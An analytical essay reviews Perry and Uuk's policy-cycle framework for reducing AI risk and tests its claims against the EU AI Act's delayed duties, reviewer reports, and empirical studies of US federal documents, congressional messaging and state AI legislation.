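Perry and Uuk contrast AI risk with noise pollution, which is easy to identify and manage. An inspector can measure the noise outside a factory, a legislature can set a limit, and the neighbours can hear whether the limit works. There is no equally simple way to measure the chance that a future AI system will escape its developers' control. Many of the problems AI could cause have not happened yet, they are hard to predict, and solving one may create another. Legislators therefore have little evidence about which rules would work and struggle to state precisely what companies should do, which makes the first two conditions hard to meet.

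Perry and Uuk's remedy is to divide the subject into smaller domains and look for concrete, manageable problems within them. Their example, an education system that better supports technological growth, is odd because faster technological growth may not make AI safer.

Concrete objectives can also miss the danger. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) note in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that South Korea's AI Basic Act defines "high-performance" AI partly by a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A company can check whether its model meets that threshold, but the threshold is open to Governor Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that smaller models may be just as dangerous. The Hugging Face hack likewise fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

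### Finding out whether a policy worked

Evaluators should ask whom a policy reaches, whom it affects by accident, and what burdens it imposes now and later. If a government required a licence to train very large models, the rule might reach the few companies it was meant for but also stop a university laboratory from doing safety research. It would create paperwork at first and might later keep new companies out of the market.

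Perry and Uuk also want evaluators to separate outputs from outcomes. A welfare programme can pay out every benefit on time and still trap people in poverty. For AI risk, the outputs might be published safety plans and completed inspections, and the outcome would be a lower chance of disaster, which nobody can observe directly.

An evaluator would learn very little about a law's effect from five years without an AI catastrophe. Even if the law halved the yearly risk from, say, 2 per cent to 1 per cent, the chance of getting through those five years without a catastrophe would rise only from about 90 per cent to 95 per cent.

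Evaluators therefore need earlier signs, such as failed safety tests and near misses. These can also mislead, since reported incidents may rise only because a new law requires companies to report them. Evaluators can also use expert judgement. When Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to imagine that governments and companies had adopted pragmatic safeguards, the number of risks that the panel gave more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five. These estimates are useful for deciding what to try, but the safeguards were hypothetical, and the researchers present the figures as summaries of expert belief.

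Politics makes evaluation harder still. Many politicians think only as far ahead as the next election and want results by then. Officials may fear that a study showing their programme failed would harm their influence and careers, so they may obstruct the study or later dismiss it as badly done, short of data or inconclusive. When a law's goals are vague, people can interpret the same results as either success or failure.

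Perry and Uuk therefore want researchers to have accurate, high-quality data, but they also ask how people working on AI risk can keep their own policies from being ended or changed for the worse. These aims conflict when a policy doesn't work. Its advocates then have the same motives as the officials Perry and Uuk warn about, and perhaps stronger ones, because they believe lives depend on the policy. The evidence that it isn't working will usually be weak enough for them to explain away.

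There is a fair case for giving policies some protection from early repeal. If a policy's main benefit is preventing a disaster, it will look like a waste of money to anyone who counts only visible results, and a new government may repeal it before it has had a chance to work. A guaranteed trial period or several years of secure funding would reduce that risk without concealing how the policy performs. But if the responsible agency could choose its own evaluator or control the data, it could hide poor results. Before the law takes effect, drafters could also name the evaluator, the measures and the results that would count as failure. People would still argue about the findings, but it would be harder to change the criteria once the results were known.

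### High marks on paper

Prabhakar and colleagues' framework grades the AI policies of seven countries and the European Union but does not measure their outcomes. Evaluators gather all the official AI policies a government has in place on a fixed date and judge them on 25 criteria in five categories, such as risk governance and users' rights. They score each criterion from 1 (a search finds no relevant provision) to 5 (the provisions are detailed and complete) and must cite the text that justifies the score. If they cannot find out whether a provision exists, they leave the criterion unscored so that a government does not lose points because its documents are hard to obtain.

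One of the five categories, "effectiveness and feasibility", covers only whether a policy looks ready to work, for instance whether the responsible agency has legal authority and stable funding. Prabhakar and colleagues state that a high score does not prove that anyone enforces the policy or that it has made people safer. They leave the comparison of scores with enforcement records and incidents to later research.

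The weighting is another reason to treat the overall score with care. Each category supplies a fifth of the total, and enforceability is one of six equally weighted criteria in its category, so a government that fell from the top mark to the bottom on enforceability would lose only about 0.13 points out of 5. Prabhakar and colleagues sensibly advise readers to start with the category results. In an illustrative example, they give the EU's AI Act a 5 for legal force, because it is binding legislation, and Singapore's detailed but voluntary guidance a 2. The Act would earn that 5 even though many of its central duties do not yet apply.

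### The European Union postpones its own rules

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. According to Prabhakar and colleagues, it requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to manage risks, control the quality of their data, document the system, allow for human oversight and monitor performance after sale. The first of these duties were due on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force and postponed the duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

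Perry and Uuk had federal republics in mind. The EU is a union of states, but like a federation, it makes law centrally and relies partly on national authorities to enforce it. This makes the third and fourth conditions harder to meet, because the Act needs capable leaders and lasting support in 27 countries as well as in Brussels.

The clearest gap was in the second condition, because the Act depends on technical standards to turn broad duties into specific instructions, and Prabhakar and colleagues describe those standards as incomplete. They add that the Act needs adequate institutional capacity and coordination among the enforcing bodies, so the capacity McLaughlin describes was in question too. The first condition is harder to judge, because nobody can test the theory behind duties that have not yet applied. The delay also does not show whether the leaders in charge lacked skill or commitment.

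The postponement alone does not show that political support for the Act had faded, or that other goals, such as investment in AI, had overtaken safety. It is consistent with both, but legislators who fully supported the Act might also have delayed it to get the standards right. Explaining the delay by fading support would be circular if the delay were the only evidence that support had faded.

The first argument for postponing is that those standards are unfinished. Without them, a company would have to guess how to comply, and might pay for tests and paperwork that the final standards made useless. Large firms can afford that more easily than small ones. National authorities that were not ready might also enforce the same duty differently, and a chaotic first year could discredit the whole Act.

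But people whom a high-risk system treats unfairly must wait longer for the Act's protection. The delay also rewards companies that put off preparing and penalises those that spent money to meet the original date. It takes pressure off the bodies writing the standards, and companies may now reasonably expect another extension if the work runs late again. Legislators could have kept the duties that were already clear and postponed only those that needed a standard, though sorting them would have taken time, and little was left.

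The delay affects catastrophic risk less than one might expect from its length, because the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, including extra ones for models that pose "systemic risk", have applied since August 2025. For the high-risk duties, the delay is justified only if the EU uses the time to finish the standards and equip the authorities. If it has done neither by December 2027, companies will face the same uncertainty as in 2026, and the people the Act was meant to protect will have gained nothing from the sixteen-month wait.

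## How has the framework been used, and how well does it stand up?

The journal received Perry and Uuk's manuscript on 5 April 2019 and accepted it on 2 May, after five reviewers had commented. Most of them liked it and asked mainly for clarifications and corrections, but two raised more basic problems.

The third reviewer could not see what the manuscript contributed as a research paper. The reviewer thought it made a good case for a new approach but did little with it, and called the discussion of the policy cycle "more of a top-level taxonomy than any sort of framework". This reviewer wanted Perry and Uuk to build a formal framework and then evaluate it, perhaps by asking independent experts to assess it or by applying it to known cases. The fourth reviewer complained that the manuscript gave no reason for choosing some sources and contexts over others.

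Perry and Uuk resubmitted the work as an essay, as another reviewer had suggested. They replied that they were starting a discussion that might lead to empirical research, so an evaluation was outside their scope. They also declined to add a method section, but stated in the text that they had selected the primary sources for each theory. The third reviewer's second report consisted of one line, "OK to accept as an essay."

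The reply answers the complaint about what kind of work this is, since a list of questions doesn't need test results. But Perry and Uuk also make claims about the world, for instance that proposals "will be much more effective" if the people making them understand the politics of getting them passed and carried out. That may well be true, but calling the work an essay is not evidence for it. A short case study following one technology law through all five stages would have shown whether the framework's questions reveal anything that an ordinary history of the law would miss.

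The paper is harder to defend on its sources. Perry and Uuk rely on a textbook by James Anderson for the stages themselves, and mostly on a survey chapter by Nikolaos Zahariadis for the multiple streams framework. Both are sensible places to start, but neither is what most scholars would consider a primary source. Primary sources alone would not explain why Perry and Uuk chose these theories and left out others.

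### The trouble with stages

Perry and Uuk concede that the policy cycle has drawn heavy criticism. They cite Paul Sabatier's objections that the cycle is not a causal theory and has a strong top-down bias. They use his work on coalitions and implementation elsewhere.

The first objection is that the cycle lists the stages but doesn't explain why a proposal moves from one to the next. It therefore makes no predictions that an outcome could disprove. For example, someone who knew in August 2024 that California's SB 1047 had reached the governor's desk could not have used the cycle to predict whether Newsom would sign it.

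The top-down bias comes from looking at policy from lawmakers' point of view. This treats everyone further down as carrying out the law well or badly, but inspectors, judges and companies often decide what a rule means in practice. So do the bodies that write technical standards for the EU's AI Act.

Perry and Uuk name Anderson as a defender of the policy cycle but do not give the defence. The best defence is probably that the cycle organises policymaking into stages, which is useful even if it predicts nothing. For example, a campaigner who has spent a year working to get a bill passed can use the cycle to notice that nobody has thought about who will enforce it. For causal explanations, Perry and Uuk turn to other theories, which they place under the relevant stage.

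This is a fair defence of a checklist, but placing a theory under one stage can mislead readers. Perry and Uuk acknowledge that the advocacy coalition framework covers the whole policy process, yet they discuss it almost entirely under adoption, so a reader could easily miss that coalitions keep fighting after a law passes.

### What the essay leaves out

Perry and Uuk list three theories they did not discuss. Institutional rational choice explains policy by how rules shape the choices of people pursuing their own interests. Punctuated equilibrium explains why policies stay much the same for years and then change suddenly. Policy diffusion explains how governments copy one another.

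Perry and Uuk also leave open whether any of their theories apply to international governance. If none do, they write, the theories' value depends on how much domestic policy can reduce AI risk. This is a significant concession because they use an arms race as their example when arguing that policy windows are scarce. Ending an arms race takes at least two governments, so a policy window in Washington may be of little use unless one is open in Beijing at about the same time. Their theories can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

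The closing list of questions has gaps of its own. It contains 37 entries, if each bullet point counts as one.

| Part of the essay | Questions |
|---|---|
| Overall thesis | 1 |
| Types of policy | 3 |
| Agenda-setting and formulation | 14 |
| Adoption | 4 |
| Implementation | 8 |
| Evaluation | 7 |

Perry and Uuk give the early and late stages of policymaking about equal attention, with 14 questions on the first two stages and 15 on implementation and evaluation. Adoption has only four, which cover which alternatives can win approval, which strategies would help, who might join a coalition and what outside organisations could do. None is about who can veto a bill, although vetoes are central to the essay's own account of adoption and a veto stopped SB 1047. A question about veto points does appear under implementation. Formulation is also thinly covered, since most of the 14 early questions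 concern attention, framing and access to officials, and hardly any concern how to draft a policy. No question mentions other countries.

The list also mixes questions that a researcher could spend years on, such as "How many policy windows will there be for a particular issue?", with ones that a drafter can quickly ask about a particular bill, such as "Is the policy unambiguous?" It works better as a checklist for drafters and campaigners than as a research agenda, though Perry and Uuk hoped for new research.

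### Who has used it?

The clearest documented uses of the essay are minor. Matthijs Maas's literature review, LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (2023), lists its definition of AI policymaking strategy. But the review is deliberately inclusive. It covers 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI alone, plus terms for policy and governance, and Maas warns that not all of its terms are widely used or even accepted as useful. The listing therefore doesn't show that researchers have adopted the term. Maas also knew the work early, since Perry and Uuk thank him for comments.

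The other use is a single citation in Schiff's *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (2023), which cites the essay and one other work for the expectation that the 2020s would be a period of significant AI policymaking. Perry and Uuk made no forecast for the decade. Schiff's article uses the multiple streams framework to study agenda-setting for AI. The essay also covers agenda-setting, but the article builds on the political science literature instead.

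### What the government's own documents show

Daniel Schiff and other political scientists have done the sort of research that Perry and Uuk asked for. The essay may not have prompted their work, but their findings can be used to check the essay's claims.

For the 2023 article, Schiff analysed 63 strategic documents on AI from 2016 to 2020 that the federal government had collected on its AI website. Most came from executive agencies. Schiff read about 2,300 pages and labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, solutions and events they mentioned. Schiff wanted to find out whether officials saw AI in the traditional way, as a matter of economic growth and international competition, or gave equal weight to social and ethical concerns.

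Nearly 96 per cent of the focusing events in the documents were traditional ones, such as technical advances, victories at games and moves by rival countries. Forty documents mentioned at least one such event, while only ten mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest. Public warnings about AI from people like Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk hardly appeared. This supports the worry that events like AlphaGo's victory put AI on the agenda as a contest to be won.

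The results give less support to Perry and Uuk's view that the way a problem is framed shapes the remedy. In Schiff's documents, officials adopted the language of ethics but largely kept their old remedies. Ethics came up in 57 of the 63 documents, almost as many as the 59 that discussed innovation, but it was the leading frame in only 12, compared with 40 for innovation. Four kinds of solution made up 53 per cent of all those mentioned: cooperation (mainly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, and training for the workforce. An advocate who gets the word "safety" into the opening of a national strategy may therefore have little effect on the policies it proposes.

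Schiff suggests that officials may have favoured problems like privacy because they seemed to have technical fixes, and avoided reforms that clashed with prevailing American values. Technical feasibility and fit with prevailing values are both among Perry and Uuk's criteria for which proposals survive. Very few documents proposed a stronger social safety net or redistributive taxes, which is a bad sign for basic income, Perry and Uuk's main example of an indirect AI risk policy. These explanations are tentative. Schiff did all the labelling alone and used a looser definition of a focusing event than most scholars do. The documents also leave out Congress and private lobbying.

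### Does Congress follow the public?

Perry and Uuk write that decision-makers monitor public opinion and adjust the agenda to suit it. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, examined this using about 4.9 million public Twitter messages with the hashtag "#AI" and 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. Congress posted more in weeks when the public did. A rise of one standard deviation in public messages was associated with about 1.5 extra messages from Congress, a 22 per cent increase on its weekly average of 6.7. In the other direction, public messages rose by only about 2 per cent when Congress posted more.

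When the public discussed AI and innovation, messages from Congress on that subject rose by 20 per cent. The estimated rise was 13 per cent for ethics and 4 per cent for international competition, but neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. With only 413 congressional messages about ethics in three years, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Still, ethics grew from almost nothing to about half of what Congress posted about AI, while its share of public messages rose only from 5 or 6 per cent to 8, so something other than these members of the public was probably driving the change in Congress.

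This gives Perry and Uuk modest support. Schiff cautions that an outside event could have moved both groups, and people who post about AI under a hashtag don't represent voters as a whole. A senator's message also falls far short of a law. For advocates of safety rules, the lesson is that public concern may lead Congress to discuss AI but not its dangers.

### How a bill loses its main provision and passes

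The best evidence for Perry and Uuk's central claim, that the policymaking process changes policies, comes from Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026). The study surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and traced AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado through committee hearings and floor votes.

In 2019 an Idaho Republican, Greg Chaney, sponsored a bill on the software that helps courts decide whether to release defendants before trial. The bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents denied that there was a racial bias to correct, so Chaney and other supporters began to argue for transparency instead. The bill passed unanimously because legislators removed the requirement about bias, though they kept a duty to open the software to public inspection.

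Jacobson and colleagues conclude that a vague definition of the problem can help a bill to pass but may make it harder to implement. This is an important addition to Perry and Uuk's essay, which recommends clear goals and instructions but does not consider that clarity may lose a bill votes. If it does, drafters cannot treat each stage separately, because meeting the requirements of one stage can make another harder. The finding also counts in favour of the policy cycle, since comparing the stages makes this conflict easy to see. However, the harm to implementation remains a plausible guess, because Jacobson and colleagues did not follow the laws after they passed.

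Their work also supports Perry and Uuk's 2019 observation that parts of AI policy had no settled coalitions and that there was still room for cooperation. In the survey, 65 per cent of legislators thought it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties did differ on how to regulate, with 67 per cent of Democrats preferring formal regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans. Jacobson and colleagues argue that the room for cooperation has since narrowed, as lobbying has become better coordinated and legislators have moved on to stronger measures.

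Illinois's experience of starting with a modest law qualifies Perry and Uuk's hope that one policy can ease the way for the next. In 2019, both parties supported a law requiring employers to tell applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later, a law requiring some employers using AI to report the race of applicants and hires also passed, but a small group of Republicans voted against it. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that the early agreement was partly an illusion, because Democrats may have seen the first law as a step towards stronger ones and Republicans may have seen it as a way to avoid them.

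The Idaho case also doesn't fit well with the idea that shared beliefs hold coalitions together. A trade association for bail bond companies helped write the bill. Its members stood to lose business if software led courts to release more people without bail, so they had a commercial reason to support regulation whatever they believed about algorithms. Campaigners on AI risk may find similar allies in industries that AI threatens, though these allies may leave once their own business is safe.

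The survey received responses from 129 legislative offices, about 2 per cent of those invited, and from none in California. The case studies include only laws that passed, so they cannot show why bills fail.

### Which states pass AI laws?

Most bills do fail. Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, counted 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law. States were less likely to adopt AI laws when unemployment or inflation was high. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators worried about seeming to promote a technology that destroys jobs.

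Perry and Uuk's account of politics omits the state of the economy. The early record is weak evidence against the expectation that mass unemployment caused by AI would open a policy window. Inflation in the study is a single national figure for each year, applied to every state, so its effect is hard to separate from anything else that happened that year. The pandemic also raised unemployment and disrupted legislatures at the same time. Voters who blamed AI for their lost jobs might react quite differently from voters in an ordinary downturn.

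Parinandi and colleagues found that Democrats were more likely to vote for bills protecting consumers, while votes on bills promoting the industry showed no clear party pattern. This fits Perry and Uuk's use of Lowi's idea that different kinds of policy produce different politics. States under full Democratic control were somewhat more likely to adopt AI laws, though the result was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

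A later study adds some evidence about policies that change how government works, a type that Lowi's own cases left out. In *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) sorted 386 state bills from 2025 by theme. Bills on responsible governance, many of them about government's own operations, passed most often, at 44 out of 114 (about 39 per cent), compared with 15.5 per cent of bills on transparency and trust. Denford and colleagues suspect that governance bills meet little ideological resistance. If so, the policies that Perry and Uuk call "relevant", which make good AI policy easier to develop later, may be a practical place to start. However, the themes only roughly match Lowi's types, and a bill may pass easily because it changes very little.

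Research on whether AI laws spread from state to state is still unsettled. Parinandi and colleagues found no sign that states followed their neighbours, or states with similar politics, in adopting AI laws. But in 2026 the ACLU, a civil liberties group, and CNTR, a research centre at Brown University, examined 1,804 state and federal bills and reported that the bills often borrow and refine one another's language. Both findings can be true, because legislators may copy a text without passing it, and copying may have increased since 2022. If it has, the first state to pass a law on AI risk influences legislation well beyond its borders, and a badly drafted clause can spread as easily as a good one. Perry and Uuk don't consider this in their advice on which policies to try first.

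### Catastrophic risk is still mostly untested

All of this research concerns AI policy in general, whereas Perry and Uuk were writing about catastrophic risk. Schiff left artificial general intelligence out of the analysis of policy problems because it came up less than once per document on average, across 63 documents. The laws that Jacobson and colleagues traced deal with bail, hiring, insurance and facial recognition. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), Parinandi said politicians were treating AI as "a fairly normal policy problem" and attributed this to the influence of large companies that saw AI as a chance for profit.

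It is uncertain how far findings about ordinary policy problems apply to a possible catastrophe. A danger that threatens everyone might keep the parties united for longer than a dispute over racial bias in hiring did. But rules on the most powerful models would apply to a few very rich companies, which have more to lose than the sellers of face-recognition software in Colorado and can afford much better lobbyists.
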